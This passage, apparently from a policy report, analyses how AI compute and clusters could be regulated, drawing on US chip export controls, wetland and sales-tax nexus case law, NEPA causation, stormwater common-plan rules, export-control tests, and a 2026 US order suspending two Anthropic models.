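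### Rules on individual chips

US export controls restrict advanced AI chips before anyone assembles them into a cluster, using performance cut-offs under classification codes 3A090 and 4A090. One measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, with 16-bit numbers, and almost exactly the same with 8-bit numbers. A cluster rule could adopt this measure to remove the twofold ambiguity in the US cluster threshold.

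A capacity threshold for individual chips can't limit how many a buyer collects. Chips just below the threshold are exempt, even though enough of them could match a cluster of restricted chips. Regulators also can't tell from export controls alone where a chip went after its first sale.

A registry is meant to fill this gap by recording who holds each chip and where. Seven of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international chip agreement that would start by giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier, and later add random audits and a record of each transfer.

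The draft treaty would require each government to register, within 120 days, the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of all chips in covered clusters, and how the chips are connected. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chip was moved. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction, so that nobody could take a working chip off the register by declaring it faulty.

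Registering new chips is relatively easy because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Existing chips are harder to register. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* expects that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as H100s would be enough for about ten clusters at the US order's threshold.

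Registries also go out of date when owners move chips without reporting it, which is the argument for location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the delay before the chip replies limits how far away the chip can be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would have the Commerce Department require location verification on export-controlled AI chips before they go abroad, starting within 180 days of enactment. The bill lapses if it isn't enacted before that Congress ends in January 2027. Location verification could help detect smuggling, but it wouldn't show what model a chip is being used to train.

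## Nexus tests in water, tax and environmental law

A law that covers hardware because of its link to a capable model has to define that link. American courts have faced similar problems for decades in deciding when a wetland is connected closely enough to a river for federal protection, when a seller does enough business in a state that it must collect the state's taxes, and when a project causes pollution elsewhere. None of these cases concerns AI, so the comparisons with compute are inferences that no court has endorsed.

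### Wetlands and the "significant nexus"

The Clean Water Act of 1972 prohibits discharging pollutants, including rock and sand, into "navigable waters" without a permit. Congress defined these waters only as "the waters of the United States". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers, which enforce the Act, have disagreed with landowners ever since about which swamps and ditches it covers.

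In *Riverside Bayview* (1985), the first wetlands case to reach the Supreme Court, the Court let the Corps regulate a Michigan wetland that directly bordered a navigable creek, partly because there is often no sharp line between water and solid ground. The agencies then claimed authority over all waters that migratory birds used or might use as habitat, which the Corps later admitted meant nearly all waters. The Court rejected that claim in 2001, in a case about ponds in an abandoned gravel pit in Illinois. It explained its 1985 decision by the "significant nexus" between wetlands and navigable waters, but didn't define the phrase.

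Justice Anthony Kennedy turned the phrase into a test in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Rapanos v. United States* (2006). John Rapanos had filled wetlands in Michigan without a permit, on land 11 to 20 miles from the nearest navigable water. The Court decided his case together with one about 16 acres of wet forest, about a mile from a large lake. A bank of earth separated the forest from the nearest ditch.

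Four justices would have covered only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water. Four others would have deferred to the Corps. Justice Kennedy agreed with the first group that the lower court should reconsider both cases, but for different reasons.

He measured the connection by the Act's purpose of protecting the chemical, physical and biological integrity of the nation's waters. A wetland has a significant nexus if it significantly affects that integrity in navigable waters, alone or together with "similarly situated lands in the region". "Speculative or insubstantial" effects don't count.

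A flow of water between the two places was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. A trickle may make no difference downstream, and a wetland can protect a lake by keeping floodwater and pollutants from reaching it.

Kennedy wanted similar wetlands judged together because harm accumulates. Filling every similar wetland near a lake could change the lake a great deal, even if filling one small wetland may hardly change it. The Corps had made this argument about the wet forest, warning that many such projects would together do major damage as builders developed the area's few remaining wetlands.

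He also suggested two ways to avoid investigating every site separately. The Corps could issue regulations identifying streams large enough, or close enough to navigable water, that the wetlands beside them usually have the required nexus. Without such regulations, it would have to prove the nexus case by case for wetlands beside smaller streams. But once it had proved a nexus for one wetland, it might be allowed to presume one for comparable wetlands in the region.

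The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Rapanos v. United States* (2006) called Kennedy's approach the soundest of the three because it was pragmatic. But the agencies relied on this case-by-case method for years, and the results were hard to predict. Under their guidance, field staff had to weigh a long list of hydrological and ecological factors. The Corps once found a significant nexus between wetlands and a river some 120 miles away, but in 2011 a federal appeals court rejected its claim of jurisdiction over 4.8 acres of wetlands about seven miles from navigable water. The court accepted that the Corps could consider similar wetlands together but found too little physical evidence that their effect was significant, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Precon Development Corporation, Inc. v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*.

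### Why the Court replaced it

Michael and Chantell Sackett bought a small lot near Priest Lake in Idaho in 2004 and began filling it with dirt and rocks to build a house. EPA ordered them to restore the site and threatened penalties of over $40,000 a day. EPA reasoned that the lot was near a stream on the other side of a 30-foot road, that the stream fed a creek, and that the creek fed the lake. To show that the effect on the lake was significant, it combined the lot with a large wetland complex nearby.

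In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Sacketts and rejected the significant nexus test, but they split five to four over what should replace it. The majority adopted the rule that four justices had proposed in 2006. The Clean Water Act now covers a wetland only if it has a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water, so that it is difficult to tell where the water ends and the wetland begins.

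The majority first reasoned that the Act never mentions a significant nexus, so EPA had no statutory basis for the test. The Court also required much clearer language from Congress before a federal agency could control so much private land, which states normally regulate.

Another reason was vagueness. Landowners could go to prison for a negligent violation, yet they couldn't tell when a nexus became significant. The term "similarly situated" was also unclear. EPA itself had said that almost all waters and wetlands could in theory need an individual decision, and many owners had to hire a consultant to find out whether the law applied to them.

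The majority also noted that the Corps found jurisdiction in about 75% of its decisions. That figure is weak evidence that the test was too broad, because people who own obviously dry land have little reason to ask for a decision.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the other four justices, objected that the new test was too narrow. The Act refers to "adjacent" wetlands, and a house is adjacent to its neighbour even if a fence separates them. Under the majority's test, wetlands behind the levees along the Mississippi would seemingly lose protection, even though they often help control floods. He also doubted that the new test was clear. For example, the majority accepted temporary interruptions from low tides or dry spells but didn't say how long "temporary" could be.

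The agencies are still trying to answer that question. EPA removed the parts of its January 2023 rule that conflicted with the judgment, effective 8 September 2023. Because of litigation, the amended rule applies in only 24 states, Washington, D.C. and the US territories. The other 26 states use the pre-2015 definition as the courts now interpret it. *Texas landowners' plans to build may hinge on federal rules for wetlands* (Cook, 2026) repeats these numbers from a Dallas newspaper.

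In November 2025, EPA and the Army Corps proposed to cover bodies of water that stand or flow all year "or at least during the wet season", and they received about 220,000 comments. In September 2026, EPA's *Updated Definition of “Waters of the United States”* (2026) added a narrower option, under which water would generally have to be present all year. Liskow & Lewis' *EPA And Army Corps Announce Supplemental WOTUS Proposal* (2026) explains that this option allows one ordinary dry period of up to 30 consecutive days each year. A stream that normally dries up for 30 days in August would therefore be covered, but one that normally dries up for a single day in July and another in August would not.

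As of November 2026, the agencies had not issued a final rule. According to National Law Review's *New WOTUS Rule* (2026), one was expected in late 2026 or early 2027, and more litigation might follow.

### From wetlands to clusters

For regulating compute, the most useful part of Kennedy's test is that it judges a link by the law's purpose. Nearly every data centre is connected to the internet, just as nearly all land drains into some river, so a network connection alone shows very little. For a law about dangerous models, it makes more sense to ask whether the cluster contributed materially to a model's abilities or gave people access to them.

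Considering similar clusters together would also prevent developers from evading the law by splitting work among many clusters. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and a quarter of that goes to generating attempts for reinforcement learning on 50 rented clusters. Each cluster supplies 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.5% of the total. A law that covers only clusters supplying at least 5% would cover none of them, although together they supply 25%.

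But the drafter has to define the group more precisely than "similarly situated". If the group includes all clusters of similar size in the region, a university could be covered because of work by companies it has never dealt with. The drafter could instead include only clusters that worked on the same model for the same developer within a year, and business records can show which clusters those are.

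A continuous connection would be easier to check than a significant contribution, but requiring one would exclude much of the relevant hardware. A model with 500 billion parameters occupies about a terabyte in a 16-bit format, and copying it to another site at 25 gigabits per second takes a little over five minutes. A rented cluster could receive an updated copy every hour, spend the rest of the hour generating attempts for reinforcement learning, and send back only the results. The link could be idle for most of the day even though the cluster was essential to the training run. This is similar to Kavanaugh's example of wetlands behind a levee.

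The majority in *Sackett* said in a footnote that a landowner can't escape the Act by illegally building a barrier between a wetland and the water. A compute law could likewise ignore a disconnection that an operator made to avoid the law. It should also specify how long a cluster stays covered after its last work on a model. Otherwise courts and agencies would have to argue about which interruptions are "temporary", as they do with wetlands.

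Some of the Court's objections would be weaker against a new AI law. A legislature that wrote a nexus test into its statute would avoid the complaint that an agency had invented it. The vagueness problem would remain, but it matters less when operators only have to register a cluster, so a broad test can be reasonable for that purpose even if it would be unfair as a basis for criminal penalties.

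The analogy fails mainly because a wetland stays in place and keeps doing the same thing, while a cluster can train a frontier model one day and simulate weather the next. An inspector's findings about a wetland will probably still hold a year later, but a decision about a cluster could be out of date within hours. However, somebody has to assign each computing job, which usually leaves a contract or a log. Regulators should therefore often have better evidence of a past link for clusters than for wetlands, though their predictions about future links will be less reliable.

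### From physical presence to economic thresholds

American states tax most retail sales. When residents buy goods from an out-of-state seller, the state wants the seller to collect the tax, because few people pay it voluntarily. The Supreme Court lets a state impose this duty only if the seller has a "substantial nexus" with it.

*Quill v. North Dakota* (1992) concerned a mail-order office supply company with about 3,000 customers and nearly $1 million in annual sales in North Dakota, but no offices or staff there. The Court held that the state couldn't make Quill collect the tax, because a substantial nexus required physical presence. Quill owned a few floppy disks in the state, containing software that it licensed to customers, but the Court considered these too slight to count.

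The justices knew the line was somewhat artificial. They kept it partly because it was clear and the mail-order industry had relied on it since a 1967 decision. Congress could also change it at any time.

Online shopping made the rule much more expensive for states. South Dakota estimated that it lost $48 million to $58 million a year in uncollected tax. In 2016 it passed a law that ignored physical presence and covered any seller that met either of two conditions in a year:

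- more than $100,000 in sales of goods or services delivered into the state
- 200 or more separate transactions for delivery into the state.

The law contradicted *Quill*, and the state wanted the Court to reconsider that decision. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Court overruled *Quill* by five votes to four. Writing for the majority, Kennedy pointed out that under the old rule, a firm with one salesperson in each state had to collect tax everywhere, while a firm with 500 salespeople in one place and a nationwide website did not. States had also begun to stretch the meaning of physical presence. Massachusetts, for example, had proposed to count apps and cookies (small files that websites store on customers' devices) as physical presence.

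The majority found that sellers above South Dakota's thresholds clearly had a substantial nexus with the state. It also noted that the state had reduced the burden on sellers by exempting small ones, not applying the law retroactively, standardising many of its tax rules and providing software for calculating the tax. The four dissenters agreed that the 1967 decision had been wrong, but thought a change with such large economic effects should be left to Congress. They worried about small businesses facing over 10,000 tax jurisdictions.

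Other states with a sales tax also adopted economic thresholds. South Dakota's threshold of 200 transactions worked less well than its threshold of $100,000 in sales. A seller of $5 stickers could reach 200 transactions with only $1,000 in sales, and collecting the tax could cost more than the tax itself. South Dakota dropped the transaction threshold in 2023 and kept the sales threshold.

### What a sales threshold would do for compute

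*Wayfair* suggests that a law can replace a disputed link with a quantity that a company already records. For example, a law might cover a cloud provider once it had sold a set amount of compute to frontier model developers in the past year. The provider could tell from its own sales whether it was covered, without having to decide whether its role in any particular model was "significant".

A compute law should probably set its threshold in FLOP rather than dollars. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $100,000 buys about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4% of the EU's threshold for the strictest class of model, and it would buy twice as much if the price halved. Falling prices would therefore let ever larger jobs stay below a fixed dollar threshold, whereas inflation gradually makes South Dakota's threshold cover smaller sellers.

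The transaction count also illustrates the problem with counting jobs or user requests. A popular chatbot handles many short requests, while a single training run could be one job on a provider's records. A threshold based on the number of jobs would cover a provider with many small customers before the one that supplied the training cluster.

Unlike a shop collecting sales tax, which knows where it sends a parcel, a cloud provider may not know what a customer is training. It therefore can't always tell which sales to count unless customers have to state their purpose, as buyers do under some export controls.

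Sales tax rises and falls with sales, so a seller just above the threshold collects little. A safety audit, by contrast, costs about the same whether the provider has barely crossed the threshold or exceeded it tenfold. This is another reason to set a higher threshold for expensive duties than for simple reporting.

### Where a model has to be

Territorial clauses in AI laws raise the same choice between physical presence and participation in a market. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is established or where the chips are. For AI systems, which include the software around a model, it also covers foreign providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) if the system's output is used in the EU, again regardless of where the chips are.

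New York's RAISE Act, in the version signed in December 2025, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which combines a market test with a physical one. The table applies both clauses to invented models, assuming each model is above the relevant compute threshold.

| Model | EU AI Act | New York's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Texas, sold in Paris and New York | Covered | Covered |
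| Trained in Texas, sold only in Paris | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Trained partly in Buffalo, sold only in Asia | Not covered | Covered |
| Trained in Texas, used only by the developer's staff there | Not covered | Not covered |

The phrase "in part" has no minimum. A California developer with one engineer in Brooklyn or a small test server in Buffalo might have developed its model partly in New York. Quill's floppy disks were a similarly small presence, and the Court refused to treat them as a substantial nexus.

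The broad wording probably does little harm, since the Act also requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, which few companies reach. The same clause would be much harder to defend in a law that covered small clusters. Such a law could require a minimum share of the work or of the sales to take place in the state.

*Wayfair* also doesn't settle whether a state may regulate AI training in another state. It allowed a state to require out-of-state sellers to collect tax on goods delivered to its residents. A New York rule about how a company in Texas secures its training cluster reaches further into another state's affairs, even if New Yorkers use the resulting model.

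### Environmental review and distant causes

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Almost any project has effects that lead to others, so courts have had to decide how far along the chain of effects an agency must look.

In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the truck safety agency had written rules for Mexican trucks. Congress had barred the agency from processing most of the trucks' applications until it issued the rules, and the President planned to lift a ban on the trucks once the rules were in place. Environmental and labour groups argued that the agency should have studied the pollution from the additional trucks.

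The trucks couldn't come without the rules, so the rules were a cause of the pollution in the ordinary sense, but the Court unanimously held that this wasn't enough. NEPA requires a "reasonably close causal relationship" between an agency's action and an effect, similar to the limit courts place on liability for accidents. The decision to lift the ban belonged to the President, and the agency had no power to keep out trucks that met the safety and financial requirements, so a study of their pollution couldn't have changed what the agency did.

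Lower courts sometimes required agencies to consider more distant effects when those agencies had more power to act on them. In 2017, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., told the federal energy regulator to estimate the greenhouse gases from power plants that would burn gas from a new pipeline, or explain why it couldn't. The regulator could have refused to approve the pipeline because of environmental harm, so the court thought the estimate might matter to the regulator's decision.

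*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railway that would connect an oil-producing area in Utah to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves railways, had prepared an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The same appeals court found the study inadequate because the Board hadn't fully examined additional oil drilling upstream of the railway or refining downstream on the Gulf Coast.

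The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that the Board had to study the railway itself but not separate projects that the railway might encourage, especially as the Board had no authority over drilling or refining. He also told courts to give agencies substantial deference on how far a study should go, because repeated litigation had made reviews longer and delayed construction.

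An effect that occurs far away or much later can still count if it comes from the project under review. Kavanaugh's example was polluted runoff that harms fish many miles downstream. The other three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board lacked authority to reject the railway over what its customers might do with the oil.

Congress may change the process again. Hunton's *Federal Bipartisan Permitting Legislation Expected to Clear Senate Today* (2026) reported in November that the Senate was about to vote on a bill that would reform reviews under NEPA and several other environmental laws. The bill would then go to the House.

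### Who is close enough to a model

Many firms are causes of an AI model in the loose sense that the developer couldn't have trained it without them. They include the chip manufacturer, the power company and the firm that installed the cooling system. The reasoning in *Public Citizen* sensibly supports not putting model-safety duties on all of them, because a duty achieves little if the firm has neither the information nor the power to act on it.

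| Firm | Could it act on a risk from the model? | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Power company that must serve every customer | Hardly | None specific to the model |
| Cloud provider renting out the training cluster | It could refuse or end the contract | Keep customer records, report large jobs |
| Developer | It could change, test or withhold the model | Manage the model's risks |
| Firm serving the finished model | It could restrict users or stop the service | Control access, report incidents |

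*Seven County* helps separate work on a model from later projects that use it. Pre-training and reinforcement learning for the same release are parts of one project, even if they take place in different states. An unrelated firm that downloads the model two years later and builds a product has started a separate project, and the owner of the original training cluster shouldn't be responsible for that product.

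However, the judgment would be a poor guide to grouping clusters by distance or date. Two stages of one training run can be months apart and on different continents. If a compute law treated work done at different times and places as separate, developers could easily structure their projects to avoid it.

NEPA also differs from a connection test, which decides whether a private company has any duties at all. NEPA already applies to the agency, and the argument is about what the agency must study. Deference to an agency's judgement is easier to accept when a mistake makes a study too short than when it exposes a company to fines.

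Finally, lawmakers may deliberately extend some AI laws further upstream than NEPA. A chip manufacturer has no control over a model, but it controls whom it sells chips to. The limits in *Public Citizen* are a reason against requiring the manufacturer to test models, but not against requiring it to keep sales records.

### Small sites under one plan

Federal stormwater rules directly address projects divided into small pieces. Builders who disturb at least one acre of land generally need a permit, because rain washes soil from construction sites into rivers. A smaller site also needs one if it belongs to a "larger common plan of development or sale" that will disturb at least an acre in total.

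Suppose a company plans ten houses on neighbouring half-acre lots and builds one each year. Each lot is below the one-acre threshold, but the plan covers five acres, so every lot needs a permit from the start. The rule counts all the land the plan will eventually disturb, so the company can't avoid the permit requirement by building slowly.

Under EPA's general permit for construction, many things count as evidence of a plan, including advertisements, zoning applications and surveyors' stakes. EPA also lets builders treat projects within a plan as separate if they are at least a quarter of a mile apart and nobody is disturbing the land for a connecting road or pipeline. Once a plan is finished, later rebuilding on one lot counts as a new project.

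This approach would solve the problem of operators spreading a large cluster over several sites. If a developer placed 5,000 H100s at each of 24 sites, each site would have a peak speed of about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, around a twentieth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Together the sites would reach 1.2 × 10²⁰, which is above the threshold. A common-plan rule would count them together if the developer intended to use them on one model, even before the last site opened.

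The rule would also treat the clusters of twenty-four unrelated universities with the same hardware as separate, because the universities have no common plan. Strangers who fine-tune a released model one after another have no common plan either, so adding up their work would still require a separate aggregation rule for modifiers.

EPA's quarter-mile exception wouldn't suit a compute law, because clusters thousands of miles apart can work on the same model. EPA's treatment of connecting roads and pipelines is closer to what such a law needs. For clusters, the equivalent evidence of a connection would be shared model files, a common budget, or software that assigns parts of one training run to different sites.

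That evidence is much harder to see than a housing estate. Someone who buys a half-acre lot can see the neighbouring lots and read the developer's advertisements, but a small cloud provider may see only its own part of a job. The provider can't apply a common-plan rule unless the AI developer has to tell every supplier that the job belongs to a larger project and how large that project will be.

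## Tracing goods to their uses in export control and nuclear safeguards

Like a cloud provider that sees only part of a training run, an exporter of machine parts can't watch what its customer does. Export control still has several ways to link goods to dangerous uses, and the United States already applies some of them to AI chips and models.

The Export Administration Regulations are the main US rules on exporting commercial goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes two steps for exporters. They first check whether an item is subject to the regulations, which cover all US-made goods wherever they are located. If it is, they need a licence only if another provision requires one, usually because of what the item is, where it is going or what it is for.

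Four tests in these rules depend on a link to something else. The content and origin tests determine whether US rules apply to foreign-made goods at all, and the design and purpose tests help determine whether an exporter needs a licence.

| Test | Kind of link | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed | Design | Development gave the item properties that a controlled function needs, or the item is a part for a controlled product |
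| Minimum content | Content | Controlled US parts make up more than a set share of the item's value |
| Foreign direct product | Origin | The maker used specified US technology, or equipment based on it |
| End use | Purpose | The exporter knows that the item will serve a restricted purpose |

### Specially designed

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats an item as "specially designed" if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled function or level of performance. For example, the control list entry for devices that set off explosives does not cover a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal to other equipment but has a short range and simple encoding. The entry does cover a device with a longer range, advanced encoding and signals specific to blasting caps.

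For parts, accessories and software, the definition is much broader and covers anything for use in or with a controlled product. Six exclusions then narrow it. They release a part if:

- officials have decided that it isn't specially designed
- it is a simple item such as a screw, washer or wire
- it matches a part of an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product that is already in production
- its developer meant it for both controlled and uncontrolled products
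- its developer meant it for general use
- its developer meant it only for uncontrolled or lightly controlled products.

The exclusion for matching parts doesn't depend on a part's history. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), it can release a part originally developed for a controlled product if an ordinary pick-up truck now uses the same part. A civilian aircraft's fuel pump also stays outside the definition if a manufacturer only reshapes it to fit a military aircraft, but not if its performance changes too. The exclusions based on the developer's intentions require documents from the time of development, such as contracts or marketing plans.

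According to the FAQs, the drafters listed minor parts by name to avoid subjective terms such as "insignificant." This makes the test more predictable than the "significant nexus" test for wetlands, but it also makes the definition long and complicated.

A design test suits equipment with one obvious purpose, and AI chips don't have one. The exclusion for general-purpose parts would probably exempt most of the chips in even the largest training cluster. The exclusions don't apply to complete products, so a cluster with a network built for huge training runs might still meet the test. A rented cluster of standard servers probably wouldn't, even if it were used for essential reinforcement learning.

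### US content

US rules cover a foreign-made product if controlled US parts account for more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for a few destinations, including Iran and North Korea. This test would cover a $200,000 foreign-made machine with $30,000 of controlled US parts (15%) if it is going to Iran, but not if it is going to most other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* explain how to calculate a machine's US share. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, a US part counts if the machine needs it to function, normally includes it and is re-exported with it. Parts that could go to the same destination without a licence generally don't count, so the same machine's US share can differ between buyers.

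The calculation adds up small contributions, so sixty controlled parts worth 0.5% each make 30%, which is above both limits. A compute law could add up the work of many small clusters in the same way. But the content test puts the finished product, not the sixty suppliers, under the rules, so it doesn't help decide which clusters should have duties.

For some sensitive goods, US rules set no minimum share of US-made content. Certain chip-making machines bound for China can come under these rules because they contain a single US-made chip.

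### Foreign direct products

US export rules can cover a product with no US parts because of how it was made. Suppose a Japanese company uses controlled US technology to build a machine, and a factory in Taiwan uses that machine to make an advanced AI chip for a European firm. US rules can cover the chip even if it never enters the United States.

The foreign direct product rule covers specified goods made directly with US technology or software. It also covers goods from a plant if the whole plant, or a "major component" of it, is a product of that technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine can be enough to bring a chip under the rule, with no minimum US share of the chip's value.

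This link could cover most of the world's electronics, because so many chip factories use US technology. The regulations limit it by listing the relevant technologies and products and, in most versions, the destinations or buyers. A compute law based on origin would need similar limits. Otherwise, it could treat all models trained on a common type of chip alike, whatever their size or abilities.

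### End use and knowledge

An end-use control can apply to an ordinary chip because of what the buyer plans to do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supercomputer, advanced-node integrated circuits, and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* require a licence to export many chips and computers if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in China or certain other countries. The restricted uses include building, installing, operating, maintaining and repairing the supercomputer, and making equipment that will go into it. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* expanded these controls in October 2022.

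A supercomputer, for this purpose, has a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP per second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. An H100 can reach about 67 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, so about 1,500 of them would qualify. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI, their combined speed is 1.5% of the threshold in the 2023 executive order, but at 40% utilisation they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 200 days. The definition ignores 16-bit and 8-bit speed, so a chip built mainly for low-precision AI arithmetic could count for much less.

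The exporter's knowledge is the crucial condition. FindLaw's *Specially designed* reproduces the parallel rules on arms exports, which define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if an exporter consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The rules on commercial exports use much the same definition, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions.

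Proving what a supplier knew can still be hard. The Bureau can avoid the problem by telling an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence because of the risk of a restricted use. If officials give this notice orally, they must confirm it in writing within two working days. After that, the exporter can't claim ignorance of the licence requirement.

Some controls instead use ownership, which is easier to check than purpose. The same section restricts sales of certain AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere, and gives a Chinese cloud provider abroad as an example. In September 2025, a new rule extended restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they own at least 50%. In November 2025, the government suspended that extension for a year.

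### The weights rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes as a system of licences for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced models. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the control on weights covered certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights. The compute threshold was 10²⁶ operations.

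The rule also applied the direct product test to weights produced outside the United States. US rules would cover them if the plant that produced the model consisted of controlled chips or had them as a major component. For example, if a Brazilian company trained a closed model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s in São Paulo, the weights would come under US rules. They would stay covered after fine-tuning or quantisation (storing the parameters with fewer bits).

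This is a connection test in reverse, since it covers a model based on the hardware that produced it. Its terms, borrowed from manufacturing, are also difficult to apply to models. "Major component" includes testing equipment, so on a literal reading, using controlled chips only to evaluate a model might be enough to cover it. The drafters may not have intended that, but a company would have to consider it.

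On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with much of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would write a replacement. It also told its officials not to enforce the rule. But GAO later found that the announcement had only begun the rescission process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress.

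The clause on foreign-made weights was still in the official text on 17 August 2026, so a later instruction to officials could revive enforcement without new legislation.

### Guidance on training with exported chips

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three guidance documents that the Bureau issued on the day it announced the rescission. One is a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) describes it as a warning about letting US chips train Chinese models, but the licence requirement is narrower.

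A chip supplier may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement extends this to chips already abroad that are transferred or put to a new use, and to Americans who help with the training. It mostly explains how existing law applies, since the regulations already restricted Americans' support for such weapons and for some military-intelligence work.

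This is close to a connection test for training hardware, with no compute threshold. It could cover a 10²³ FLOP model for designing a chemical weapon but wouldn't cover a 10²⁷ FLOP model for a bank. However, the supplier needs to know which model the chips will train and what that model is for. The model's purpose is much harder to establish, especially if the developer intends it for many customers.

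Suppliers therefore have to investigate their buyers. Kharon, which sells data for this kind of screening, says the guidance requires companies to look for hidden Chinese ownership, verify statements about end use and learn to recognise military-intelligence customers. These checks may stop a careless sale, but they are less likely to stop a customer that uses the chips for ordinary work for a year and then trains a military model.

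### The halt to two Anthropic models

In June 2026, export controls were applied directly to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected customers could use it.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

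Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a government order that it calls the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It reports that the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

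Two weeks later, the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that exporting the models no longer required a licence. He added that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

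The order didn't depend on training compute or chips, and the servers that had run Fable 5 could run another model the same day. It was therefore targeted far more precisely than any hardware rule. But nobody outside the government could have predicted the order from a published threshold, and its restriction on foreigners also cut off American customers.

It also extended an older idea in export law, the "deemed export". Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A chatbot user normally receives answers, not the model's weights or code, but an order against "all access" treats those answers as sensitive too. Mondaq warns that companies may also have to consider indirect use, such as an internal tool that passes a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

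This kind of order works only while the developer controls the weights. If Anthropic had published them, suspending its service would not have stopped others from running copies. The regulations also generally exclude published software and technology, which limits how far export control can restrict openly released models.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic later circulated would make a repeat harder. It would leave suspensions to a federal judge and explicitly bar other officials from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. It might still be open to dispute whether a restriction on foreign users alone would count as a suspension.

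### How nuclear safeguards measure material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. It plans inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kilograms if it is less enriched.

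Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Smaller amounts are still covered by safeguards, so a country can't exempt its plutonium by holding only 7 kilograms. Inspectors aim to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, but allow a year for low-enriched uranium because it needs much more work before it can be used in a weapon.

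The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies a design test to equipment. Its members may supply countries without nuclear weapons with items "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing weapon-usable material only if safeguards apply to that material. Since 1974, supplier countries have published lists of such items, including reactor vessels and parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The word "prepared" extends the test to ordinary equipment adapted for nuclear work.

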